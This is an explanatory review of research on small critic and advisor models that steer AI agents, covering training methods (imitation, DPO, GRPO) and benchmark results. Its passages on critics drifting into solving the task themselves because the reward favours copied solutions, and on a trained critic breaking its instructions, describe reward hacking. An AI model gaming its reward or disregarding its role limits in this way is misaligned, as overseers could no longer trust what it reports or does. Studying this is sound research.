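Where the message appears may also matter. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) kept the wording of a note about a failed tool call fixed and changed its position. The agent could not fix some of the errors, such as a refused permission, and the right response to these was to stop and tell the user. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 95% of cases with no note. It did so in only 2% when the system deleted the failed call and attached the note to the user's earlier request, and in 100% when the failed call stayed in place and the same note followed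 in a new message. The gap between the two arrangements was equally large for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, but the remaining models, on average, took the right next action about equally often under both. In Lindenbauer and colleagues' test, the reflections arrived in a summary that had replaced the steps they criticised, so the agent could no longer look at the evidence. Nobody has tested whether the same reflections would work better with those steps still in view.

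Finally, the TextWorld list was always correct, and a critic model's list would not always be. Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 Blocksworld plans that each contained an impossible action. It recognised 70 of the plans as invalid but correctly identified the action and the reason in only 8. GPT-4 is far behind current models, but a critic that lists alternatives still has to know which actions would be right as well as notice that something is wrong. Errors in its list could be harmful because agents tend to copy concrete suggestions, as *Steer, Don't Solve* observed when a strong critic gave detailed advice.

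## A small critic that guides larger coding agents

A critic can't give a coding agent a list of valid moves. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (June 2026), Gandhi, Xie and colleagues instead had the critic comment on strategy and forbade it to write code. They trained two small critics, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and used them to guide six larger agents whose parameters stayed fixed. With whichever critic helped it more, each agent solved more of SWE-bench Verified than it did alone, by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points.

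### What the critic reads and writes

The agents run in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple program in which a model issues one shell command per step. An agent has 150 steps to explore the code, edit it and submit a patch. Every 5 or 10 steps, the system calls the critic, which reads the task description, the trajectory so far and its own earlier feedback. The system then adds the critic's reply to the agent's prompt.

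The reply is a filled-in form covering 12 kinds of error:

| Group | Errors |
|---|---|
| Specification | Breaking the task's requirements; stepping outside the agent's role; repeating steps; not noticing that the work is finished |
| Reasoning | Misunderstanding the problem; choosing the wrong tool; inventing facts or tool output; missing or misreading information |
| Coordination | Drifting off the task; pursuing a goal that doesn't serve it; forgetting earlier findings; not checking the work |

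For each error it detects, the critic writes one sentence of evidence and one sentence on how to recover, without code or commands. It then gives the run a status (on track, needs correction, or critical) and adds one or two sentences of overall guidance.

Most of the critic's instructions limit when it may intervene and what it may say. Its default status is "on track", and it may use "critical" only when a bad edit has broken a source file or the agent has repeated exactly the same action at least three times without progress. It must not propose a different technical approach or say where in the code to look. According to the prompt, these limits exist because needless interventions make an agent doubt itself and get stuck in loops.

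After step 100, the system adds a budget reminder to the critic's instructions. Unsubmitted work will be lost, so the critic should recommend submitting if the agent is stuck or has made code changes that address the issue.

### A duplicated method in Django

One of the benchmark's tasks required adding an `__iter__` method to the class that the web framework Django uses to split long lists into pages. The agent, Meta's open coding model CWM-32B, tried to insert the method after a particular line using `sed`, a command that edits text by matching patterns. That line was still there after the first edit, so each time the agent ran the command again, `sed` inserted another copy of the method and reported no error.

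At step 10, the trained 8B critic flagged two errors (repeated steps and the wrong tool) and gave the run the status "critical". It reported that the file now contained several copies of the method. It recommended that the agent stop appending with `sed` and rewrite the file using a Python script or a heredoc (shell notation for writing a block of text into a file). The agent submitted a correct patch ten steps later.

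An untrained 8B critic reviewed a similar case on another Django task, where the agent had also edited a file with `sed`. It reported only that the agent hadn't checked its change, and it recommended running a test script that the agent had never set up. The agent gave up correcting its edit and submitted a corrupted file. The two examples come from different tasks, so they aren't a controlled comparison. But when the untrained critic raised an error, it usually flagged only a failure to check the work (330 of 354 critiques).

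### First stage: imitating a stronger critic

Gandhi and colleagues first trained the critics by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the examples. According to code-critic-model's *Qwen3 8B Critic SFT*, which describes the project's larger critic, two agents, CWM-32B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, attempted 500 tasks from the Python projects Matplotlib, Moto and SymPy. Opus wrote a critique every five steps, which produced 6,447 examples. None of the 500 tasks is in SWE-bench Verified, although both sets include tasks from Matplotlib and SymPy.

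Write $x$ for what the critic reads and $y$ for Opus's critique, made up of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ (words or parts of words). Training minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the critic, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the next token given everything before it. The loss is large when the critic finds Opus's next word unlikely. The agent's commands and the earlier critiques are part of $x$, so the critic reads them but doesn't learn to write them.

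Training improved the form of the critic's replies. In an earlier version of the paper, it raised the share of well-formed replies from the 8B critic from 43.4% to 85.8% and cut the share containing invented shell commands from 19.3% to zero.

This loss does not depend on what the agent does after reading the critique, and in the same earlier version that caused problems with CWM-32B. With the trained critic, the share of runs stuck in a loop rose from 13.6% to 31.0%, and the average run grew from 42 to 72 steps. The agent still solved more tasks, 33.0% instead of 29.2%, but with the help of a second run. If a run ended without a submission, the system restarted the task without the critic. The baseline also got a second run. Without the second run, the guided agent produced a patch on only 350 of the 500 tasks, compared with 433 for the agent alone.

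A model-assisted review attributed 78% of the stuck runs to the critic, whose most common fault was repeating its guidance too often. On one Django task, the critic intervened 13 times. At steps 60 and 100, it correctly told the agent that it was stuck in a loop viewing the same code. Although the critic's input included its earlier messages, it kept sending much the same guidance, and the agent stopped acting on it.

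### Second stage: learning from preferences

The second stage further trains the 4B critic that had learned to imitate Opus. This stage used 1,409 pairs of critiques, which Opus had judged for correctness and clarity, according to *Qwen3 4B Critic SFT DPO* (2026), a summary of the finished model by the hosting company Featherless. The critic learns to make the preferred critique in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

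The method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The older way to learn from preferences was to train a separate reward model to score texts, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write higher-scoring ones. DPO achieves the same goal with one ordinary loss function, which can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

Suppose there were a reward $r(x,y)$ for how good critique $y$ is in situation $x$. The aim is a critic that earns a high reward without straying far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, here the critic from the first stage. A constant $\beta$ sets how strongly to penalise straying. The best possible critic, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, is then

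$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

It takes the reference model's probability for each critique and scales it up or down according to the reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every critique that the model could write. Solving for the reward gives

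$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The standard model of preferences takes the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ to be $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Both critiques concern the same $x$, so $Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. What remains is a loss that contains only probabilities the models can compute:

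$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

averaged over all the pairs. In words, the loss falls as the critic favours the preferred critique over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model did. At the start the two models are identical, both ratios are 1, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the preferred critique twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss for that pair falls to about 0.626.

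Imitation gives the critic examples of good feedback, and this stage adds rejected critiques as examples of what to avoid. However, Opus judged the critiques on correctness and clarity, and a correct, clear critique can still have no effect on the agent, as the 13 interventions on the Django task showed. Training on whether the agent goes on to succeed would address this more directly.

### Results for six agents

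code-critic-model's *Qwen3 4B Critic SFT* reports the 4B critic at each stage of training. The table adds the 8B critic, which had only the imitation stage. Figures are percentages of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B | 4B, imitation | 4B, imitation + DPO | 8B, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 26.2 | 25.2 |
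| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash-30B-A3B | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 31.2 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 27.6 | 28.2 | 29.4 |

The most striking result is for GPT-OSS-120B. An untrained 4B critic lowered its score from 20.4% to 16.8%, while the same critic raised it to 34.8% after both stages of training. Simply adding a second model to the loop therefore can't explain the improvement.

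The results are less clear for GLM-4.7-Flash. The untrained critic improved this agent's performance by 8.2 points, more than half the gain from the 4B critic after imitation training. Some of the agent's failures must have been easy to fix, perhaps by almost any interruption.

DPO improved on imitation for all six agents, by 2.5 points on average. It also moved the 4B critic ahead of the 8B one for four of them. For GLM-4.7-Flash and o3-mini, though, the gain was 0.6 points, or three tasks.

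The critic also improved the results of agents it was not trained on. Of the six agents in the table, only Qwen3-Next contributed trajectories to the imitation data. Four of the other five (the two GPT-OSS models, GLM-4.7-Flash and o3-mini) had the largest gains. Transfer to other programming languages is harder to judge. On 300 tasks from Multi-SWE-bench, the 8B critic raised Qwen3-Next from 9.7% to 11.7% and Qwen3-32B from 1.3% to 3.3%, or six more tasks for each agent.

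### What the advice costs

A trained 8B critic adds $0.003 to $0.010 per task, while Opus in the same role adds $0.15 to $0.96. The gap would be wider without the cache discount, since Opus costs over a hundred times as much per token.

The table compares the two for a pair of agents, with Opus restricted to high-level advice. The Qwen3-32B results include a second run without the critic when the first ends without a submission. The last column divides cost by success rate, so it is approximate.

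| Agent | Critic | Solved | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | None | 20.0% | $0.08 | $0.40 |
| Qwen3-Next | Trained 8B | 25.2% | $0.03 | $0.12 |
| Qwen3-Next | Opus 4.6 | 38.2% | $0.17 | $0.45 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 9.6% | $0.05 | $0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | Trained 8B | 14.8% | $0.06 | $0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | Opus 4.6 | 27.4% | $0.28 | $1.02 |

With Qwen3-Next, the small critic saved more than it cost. The cost fell by more than half, which the drop in average run length from 22.8 to 19.3 steps can't explain by itself. Most of the saving probably came from a few very long runs, whose last steps are by far the most expensive. GPT-OSS-20B, whose cost fell from $0.07 to $0.03, may well have had the same problem with very long runs.

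The small critic improved these two agents a little over a quarter as much as Opus did. Whether Opus's additional improvement is worth the money depends on the agent. Opus nearly doubled Qwen3-Next's success rate at about the same cost per solved task as the agent working alone, but it doubled the cost per solved task for Qwen3-32B.

Training adds a cost that looks modest. If Opus's critiques of the training runs cost as much as its critiques of the same agents on the benchmark, the imitation data cost roughly $550. The imitation stage then ran on eight L40S processors, which are mid-range for AI training.

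### High-level advice, detailed advice and copying

Gandhi and colleagues also let Opus give detailed advice, using a prompt from Gandhi's earlier work that calls for specific instructions and has no ban on code. Agents did much better with detailed advice than with high-level advice. Qwen3-32B solved 40.6% of the tasks instead of 26.8%, and CWM-32B solved 65.0% instead of 51.4%.

To find out why, they took 50 tasks on which Opus had advised CWM-32B and measured how much of each submitted patch the agent had copied word for word from the critic.

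| Advice from Opus, every 5 steps | Lines of code per critique | Average share of patch copied | Tasks with at least 30% copied | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 6.7 | 32% | 23 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| High-level | 1.3 | 1% | 1 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

In one Django task, a function that draws checkboxes was changing its caller's set of attributes. Opus wrote out the faulty function and a corrected version, and the agent's patch reproduced the corrected code exactly and passed. In a task from Sphinx, a program that builds documentation, Opus left the choice of fix open, suggesting a check of whether some existing classes needed changes "or if a new" class was needed. The agent chose the new class and wrote 46 lines around it. The official fix contains no such class, and the patch failed.

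Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the score rose because the agent copied, not because it reasoned better. That is plausible, but the counts don't quite establish it. The agent copied often and solved ten more tasks, but the counts don't show whether those ten were the ones with copied patches. The Sphinx patch failed even with 70% of its lines copied.

The small critics learned from high-level advice because, on this account, an 8B model can't reliably write the code that makes Opus's detailed advice so useful. The direct evidence for this is thin. In the earlier version, an 8B critic trained on high-level critiques brought CWM-32B to 33.0%, and one trained on detailed critiques brought it to 32.0%, a difference of five tasks. The high-level critic had also trained on more examples, 4,532 against 3,135. Still, detailed advice gave Opus a 13.6-point advantage, and none of that advantage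 appeared in this comparison when a small model was trained on it.

### When advice becomes doing the task

The share of copied lines helps flag cases where advice may have given the agent the solution, but it doesn't define them well. In the checkbox task, Opus introduced its code with a sentence saying that the function should copy the attributes before modifying them, which is the whole fix. If Opus had stopped there, the agent could have written the same patch with a copied share of zero. The measure can also overstate Opus's help. Opus noted in the same message that the agent had already found the root cause, so the agent might have written the last two lines by itself.

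The trained critic sometimes breaks its own rules too. It is supposed to leave alternatives to the agent, yet in the duplicated-method case it proposed two. In a SymPy task, a missing package stopped the agent from running any code. The critic told it to read the source instead, which is strategy, but also named the file and line to look at. The agent had looped on the import error when working alone, but with this advice it submitted a correct patch five steps later. Both pieces of advice worked, probably better than they would have without the specifics.

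A better test might be to measure what the critic can achieve alone. If it can solve the task itself, the agent may be doing little more than carrying out the critic's solution, and a developer paying for Opus as critic would want to know how well Opus does the work itself. The agent is contributing something if the pair can solve a task that the critic can't solve alone. This is probably true of the small critics, but code-critic-model notes that the 8B critic has never been tested as a coder.

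None of this matters much to someone who just wants the bug fixed, but it does matter if the critic is meant to work with other agents and on tasks it can't solve itself. It may be hard to avoid training the critic to do the task instead of giving advice. Polezhaev and colleagues point out that when the reward depends on the agent's success, a critic can earn the maximum by giving a correct solution that the agent always copies, so good advice can't earn more. They expect this problem mainly in self-contained tasks such as maths, where the critic has all the information it needs to produce the answer.

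### How far the results carry

Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the main gains. Gandhi and colleagues compared outcomes with and without the critic on the same 500 tasks, and all six headline gains were significant at p < 0.001 in a paired test. Each guided run also shared every step before the first critique with its comparison run, so chance differences in those steps can't explain the gains.

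Each reported score with a critic is the higher of two, one with critiques every 5 steps and one with critiques every 10, while the agent without a critic has only one score. If both frequencies were equally good, choosing the higher score would add at most about one point on average. In the earlier version, the trained 8B critic scored 13.8% and 12.2% at the two frequencies with Qwen3-32B, and 25.0% and 25.2% with Qwen3-Next. So this choice can't account for gains of 10 points or more, but it makes the smaller differences between critics less certain.

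Weak baselines are a more serious problem. Working alone, Qwen3-32B got stuck in a loop in 8.0% of its runs and failed to submit anything in about a quarter of them. The budget reminder would encourage agents to submit more often, but this does not explain most of the gain for the two Qwen agents. With the critic, Qwen3-Next submitted on 99.8% of tasks instead of 92.6%, which would explain about 1.6 points of its 5.2-point gain. Qwen3-32B submitted less often with the critic, but 21% of its submissions were correct, up from 12%. Simply getting the agent unstuck seems likeliest to explain much of the gain for GPT-OSS-20B, which had a baseline of 3.0%.

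Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data may include the benchmark's projects, but argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between critics because the agent stays the same. However, Opus could still pass on a memorized fix, and detailed advice gives it the most opportunity to do so.

None of the six agents solved more than 22% of the tasks without help, and the best score with a trained small critic was 37.6%. Claude Fable 5 reaches 95.0% on the same benchmark. An agent at that level makes fewer of the crude mistakes that a 4B model can spot, and bad feedback could spoil more of its successes. *Opera* (2026), which describes another critic for coding agents, suggests how the effects of feedback change as agents improve. Among the runs that received feedback, stronger agents turned more failures into successes than weaker ones did, but they also failed more often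 on tasks they would otherwise have solved. Stronger agents may do both because they act on feedback more readily, whether or not it is right.

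## A critic trained on whether the agent succeeds

Caddie, a method that Polezhaev and colleagues published in October 2026, trains a critic only on the agent's final result. It needs no example critiques or labels for faulty steps, whereas *Steer, Don't Solve* trained its critics on another model's critiques and preferences. A frozen 4-billion-parameter agent roughly doubled its success rate on MuSiQue and ALFWorld with a trained critic of the same size.

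### One round of training

The critic and the agent both start as copies of Qwen3-4B, and only the critic's parameters change. For each training task, the procedure is:

1. The system picks a step at random, from 1 to 10 for MuSiQue and from 2 to 10 for ALFWorld. The agent works alone up to that step.
2. The critic reads the prefix and writes 16 different critiques of it. Each contains an analysis of the work so far and advice for the next steps.
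3. The system makes 16 copies of the situation, adds one critique to each, and lets the agent finish all of them.
4. A critique earns 1 if the agent then succeeds and 0 if it fails. A critique in the wrong format earns −1, and the agent doesn't run.
5. An update makes the better critiques more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The system can also run the agent $N$ times after each critique and average the results. The reward for critique $i$ is then

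$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R(\tau^{(i,n)}),$$

where $\tau^{(i,n)}$ is the $n$th completed trajectory. To decide which critiques count as better, the method compares each reward with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}.$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\hat{A}_i$ is called the advantage.

In a group of four critiques, the agent runs once after each. If it succeeds only after the first, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so the first critique gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. If three critiques lead to success and one to failure, the three get +0.58 each and the other gets −1.73, so the rarer result has the larger effect. If all four runs end the same way, the rewards don't show which critique was better, and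 the system replaces the group with another.

Because every critique in a group starts from the same prefix, a hard question doesn't count against any of them. This comparison within a group comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). As *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) explains, GRPO needs no separate model to estimate the value of each response. Polezhaev and colleagues use a variant called DAPO, which maximises

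$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sum_i |c_i|}\sum_i\sum_{t=1}^{|c_i|}\min\!\big[\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,0.80,\,1.28)\,\hat{A}_i\big].$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the updated critic's probability for token $t$ of critique $c_i$, divided by its probability under the version that generated the critique. All tokens in a critique share one advantage. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% or lower it by more than 20%, which keeps each update small.

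A single run is a noisy measure of a critique's quality. If a critique gives the agent a 50% chance of success, the reward from one run has a standard deviation of 0.50, and averaging five runs would reduce that to 0.22. On MuSiQue, five runs per critique gave smoother learning curves but about the same final performance, so Polezhaev and colleagues used one run.

Another version replaced the group mean with the agent's success rate without any critique. It improved early but later fell behind, possibly because once most critiques are better than no critique, even the weaker ones in a group get positive advantages. The comparison used only 20 tasks, so the ranking is uncertain.

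### How the agent asks for advice

During training the system chooses when to call the critic, but afterwards the agent can call it through the `call_critic` tool. The agent can't include a question, so the critic reviews the whole visible history. A call doesn't use up an action in the environment, and the agent can make at most three per trajectory. On tasks outside the critic's training, agents that called the critic usually did so once.

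The agents' prompts encourage them to ask for reviews. The ALFWorld prompt describes reviews as "part of the normal workflow, not a last resort" and tells the agent to use at least one, while the MuSiQue prompt recommends at least one request. The experiments therefore show that an agent can choose a useful time to ask for a review when its prompt encourages it to, which is easier than recognising without that encouragement that it needs help.

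### Results on the training tasks

Polezhaev and colleagues tested the critics on 200 MuSiQue questions and 134 ALFWorld games, with eight attempts at each. The agent searches 20 supplied passages in one version of MuSiQue and Wikipedia in the other. Figures are success rates in percent.

| Critic for Qwen3-4B | MuSiQue, supplied passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
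| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 23.3 | 16.1 | 20.2 |
| Untrained Kimi K3 | 29.1 | 19.2 | 30.2 |
| Trained Qwen3-4B | 46.9 | 21.1 | 49.7 |

The gains with supplied passages and on ALFWorld are far larger than the standard errors of 2 to 3 points. They also held up under changed conditions. Polezhaev and colleagues trained the ALFWorld critic on three of the six kinds of task with a limit of 12 actions, then tested it on all six with a limit of 50. The Wikipedia result is weaker evidence for the training method, because the untrained critic achieved more than half of the gain, and the trained critic's lead over Kimi K3, a much larger model from Moonshot AI, is small enough to be due to chance.

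Training the agent directly on MuSiQue worked slightly better than giving the untrained agent a critic. Adding a new critic, trained with the improved agent, raised the score further, from 49.7% to 63.6%, while the original critic added only 2.0 points. Apparently the improved agent no longer had many of the weaknesses that the original critic had learned to correct, so a developer who updates an agent may also have to retrain its critic.

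### Larger agents and new tasks

Polezhaev and colleagues then used the MuSiQue critics, without retraining them, with larger agents and on tasks unlike those in training. DeepDive consists of questions that require searching the web. The critics in the last two columns differ only in which version of MuSiQue they trained on.

| Agent | Task | No critic | Untrained Kimi K3 | Trained on passages | Trained on Wikipedia |
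|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MuSiQue, passages | 28.4 | 36.0 | 41.6 | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | MuSiQue, passages | 46.6 | 41.1 | 55.9 | – |
| Kimi K3 | MuSiQue, passages | 38.6 | 30.2 | 51.0 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | τ³-bench retail | 44.7 | 40.3 | 45.0 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | τ³-bench airline | 31.3 | 27.5 | 37.5 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | DeepDive | 27.0 | 27.3 | 29.1 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | τ³-bench retail | 50.3 | 59.7 | 59.1 | 58.1 |
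| Qwen3.8-27B | τ³-bench airline | 74.4 | 62.5 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepDive | 48.8 | 41.8 | 44.5 | 49.8 |

With supplied passages, the 4B critic improved all three larger agents by 9 to 13 points. When the agents searched Wikipedia, it improved Kimi K3 by 6.2 points and the two Qwen agents by only 0.8. (Kimi K3's baseline of 38.6% is probably a poor guide to its ability. The set-up allowed a context of only 8,192 tokens and accepted only answers that matched a reference answer almost exactly.)

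The customer-service results are encouraging for a critic trained only on search tasks, but the test sets are small. On the 20 airline tasks, the best result for Qwen3.8-27B is a gain of less than one task per run. The drop on DeepDive from 48.8% to 44.5% is also uncertain, because it is only a little over one standard error. If the drop is real, it may be because this critic trained with only 20 passages to search, which prepared it poorly for the open web.

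Kimi K3 did surprisingly badly as an untrained critic. Across the 15 combinations of agent and task that Polezhaev and colleagues tested, its advice lowered the score in eight. It even hurt another copy of itself, which fell from 38.6% to 30.2%. In one airline task, the customer wanted the cheapest route from Atlanta to Philadelphia, and the agent had found one for $216. Kimi K3 told it to make the change immediately without asking for further confirmation. The agent did so and failed, because a $207 route existed. (The run with the trained critic succeeded, but there the agent had found the cheaper route before it asked for advice.)

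A large model can be a good critic without training for the role, since Claude Opus 4.6 greatly helped the coding agents in *Steer, Don't Solve*. But a critic with more knowledge than the agent can't necessarily predict how the agent will react to a confident instruction, and Caddie's reward measures that reaction.

### Different advice for small and large agents

On DeepDive, the trained critic mostly recommends searching again or answering. Qwen3-4B, which tends to answer before it has enough evidence, gained most from advice to search for something specific. Qwen3.8-27B tends to keep searching after it has found the answer, and it gained most from being told to stop.

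In one task, the agent had to name a 2019 paper on computer networks and had already found the right title. An untrained critic told it to check a co-author's university. The agent used the rest of its budget on that and never submitted a valid title. In the matched run, the trained critic told the agent to submit the title, and it succeeded.

The evidence for this difference is only suggestive. The agent chose when to consult the critic, and the critic presumably recommended answering when the agent already had the evidence it needed, so those runs may have been close to success anyway. Polezhaev and colleagues compared them with runs without a critic on the same questions, which controls for how hard each question was but not for how much progress the agent had already made.

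### When the critic solves the task itself

In the 2019 paper example, the trained critic wrote the title for the agent to submit. In some shopping tasks, it named the function to call and the item number to use, although it is instructed not to complete the task.

In maths experiments, the critic increasingly wrote full solutions after a few hundred training steps. This follows from the advantage formula. Suppose a group of four contains one correct solution, one wrong solution and two pieces of general advice. The agent always copies a solution when it gets one, so the correct solution earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. If the agent succeeds half the time when given advice, each piece of advice earns 0.5 on average. The advantages are then +1.41 for the correct solution, −1.41 for the wrong one and 0 for the advice. The critic learns to produce more correct solutions and fewer wrong ones,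 but nothing about giving advice.

Search tasks make this harder because the prefix usually doesn't contain the answer at first. But once the agent has retrieved the evidence, the critic can read the answer from it, which could explain some of the gain on MuSiQue.

### Advisor Models: one reward for all the advice

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had already trained small advisors on task results in *How to Train Your Advisor*, which first appeared in 2025. Their method, Advisor Models, is meant for commercial models and also uses GRPO, but it bases the reward on the whole task. In their coding experiment, the advisor writes advice at the start and after every five steps. If the agent succeeds after six pieces of advice, training reinforces all six, including any that were bad. Caddie avoids this by comparing different critiques of the same prefix.

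The coding experiment aimed to save steps without solving fewer tasks. An unsolved task earned 0, and a solved one earned

$$0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \frac{40 - \text{steps}}{40},$$

so a fix in 10 steps earned 0.875 and a fix in 30 steps earned 0.625. The test set had 49 issues, all from one Python library.

| Advisor for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Issues resolved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 19.1 |
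| Untrained | 52.6% | 13.7 |
| Trained | 61.2% | 14.4 |

The untrained advisor had already achieved the saving, but with more failures, and training removed the extra failures. In one example, the advisor initially gave a long plan with a sample fix. After training, it recommended a single search command to find the relevant code.

The same advisor cut Gemini 3 Pro's average number of steps by 17%, from 31.7 to 26.3, without lowering the share of issues resolved. The abstract gives Gemini 3 Pro's reduction as 24.6%, but this figure matches the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither percentage accounts for the advisor's own calls.

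Asawa and colleagues also tested tax calculations. The model made a first attempt, the advisor commented on it, and the model revised its answer. GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one. The same trained advisor raised the score of the stronger GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test set had only 25 examples, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The advisor did not significantly improve scores on a standard set of maths problems, where its advice added little to what the larger model could already do.

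### AdviSD: an advisor that can stay silent

*ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, September 2026) introduced an advisor that runs before every response from the agent. It either writes advice or returns a fixed phrase meaning it has none. The advice applies only to the next response and does not stay in the agent's history.

AdviSD also uses GRPO with one reward for the whole task, but adds a way to correct individual decisions. After an imperfect attempt, Gemini 3.7 Flash reviews the full record and flags up to five moments when the advice should have been different. Some of these corrections are useless. For example, an agent may search for flights well without help but guess the passenger's ID when booking, so only better advice about the ID would prevent a failure. Training on a correction to the search advice can still change the advisor's other advice, because the same parameters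 produce all of it.

To filter the corrections, the system measures how strongly the original advice affected the agent's response. It has the advisor estimate how likely that response was with the advice in the prompt and without it:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{T_k}\sum_{t=1}^{T_k}\big[\log \pi(y_{k,t} \mid \text{with advice}) - \log \pi(y_{k,t} \mid \text{without advice})\big].$$

Here $y_{k,t}$ is token $t$ of the agent's $k$th response, which has $T_k$ tokens, and $\pi$ is the probability the advisor assigns to that token given the tokens before it. The system keeps a correction if $|c_k|$ exceeds a threshold, set at the 95th percentile of the values obtained by inserting advice from unrelated tasks. Corrections to moments when the advisor gave no advice skip this test, since there was nothing to remove. For each remaining correction, a copy of the advisor receives the review, and the advisor learns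 to match that copy's token probabilities without receiving the review.

Agrawal and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter advisors for two commercial models. The table gives accuracy in percent on 320 tasks from BFCL-v3, a benchmark of tool use over several turns.

| Advisor | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 54.9 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 56.1 | 54.2 |
| Another copy of the agent's model | 59.2 | 60.4 |
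| Trained on results only | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Results plus a random selection of corrections | 62.9 | 60.6 |
| AdviSD | 67.8 | 63.1 |

The random selection controls for the number of corrections, since it kept about as many as the filter. AdviSD still did better by 4.9 and 2.5 points, so its gain depends on which corrections it keeps and not just on training on fewer of them.

The same advisors helped on τ²-bench retail, where Gemini's score rose from 58.2% to 62.0% and Claude's from 57.9% to 64.9%. In telecom, where both models already scored above 91%, the gains were less than one percentage point. Advice from an untrained copy of Gemini lowered Gemini's telecom score from 91.5% to 83.6%. Kimi K3's advice had similarly hurt another copy of Kimi K3.

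During one training run, the share of moments when the advisor gave no advice rose from 23.8% to 43.5%. This keeps needless advice out of the prompt but doesn't save a model call, because the advisor still has to process the new messages to decide whether to advise. In one booking task, the advised agent made 9 tool calls instead of 14 but took no less time.

### Agents seldom ask at the right time

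Asawa and colleagues also tried making their advisor a tool that the agent could call. In principle this is the most efficient arrangement, but leading models rarely called the advisor. Training changed only the advisor, so the agent did not learn when to call it.

In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in a system where a cheap Gemini model does the work and a stronger model can advise it. A coordinating model could call the advisor at any of several points in each task. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it called the advisor an average of 0.41 times per task, and 77% of the calls came in the final third of the work.

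| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | Requests per task | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 0 | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| Coordinating model decides | 0.41 | 29.3% | $15.77 |
| Random timing | 2.53 | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| Learned timing | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| Strong model alone | – | 62.0% | $45.90 |

Its few requests helped about as much as six times as many requests made at random moments, so it had some sense of when to ask. But a small learned controller did far better. It considers only the stage of the work, whether the latest output shows an error, and whether the agent has already had advice. Even with this controller, the main problem in 58% of the remaining failures was that the agent had ignored relevant advice.

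Smaller models can also be poor at asking for help. In *Learning to Ask*, Kim, Li and Lee (2026) gave small models an advisor for maths and coding problems. The models often asked more on easy problems than on hard ones, and asking often lowered their accuracy. Many of their questions also left out information the advisor needed. Caddie avoids incomplete questions by having the critic read the full history, although the critic then has more text to process.

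Caddie's agents don't always choose the best time to consult the critic either. In one diagnostic test on MuSiQue with Wikipedia, Qwen3.8-27B could consult the critic only once. It solved 19.1% of the questions when it chose the moment itself and 25.9% when the system called the critic at step 4.

### The price of learning from results

| | Caddie | Advisor Models | AdviSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reward judges | One critique of a fixed prefix | All the advice in an attempt | All the advice, plus corrections to single decisions |
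| When advice arrives | When the agent asks, up to three times | On a fixed schedule | Before any response, unless the advisor stays silent |
| Agent during training | Qwen3-4B | Low-cost commercial models | Gemini 3.7 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
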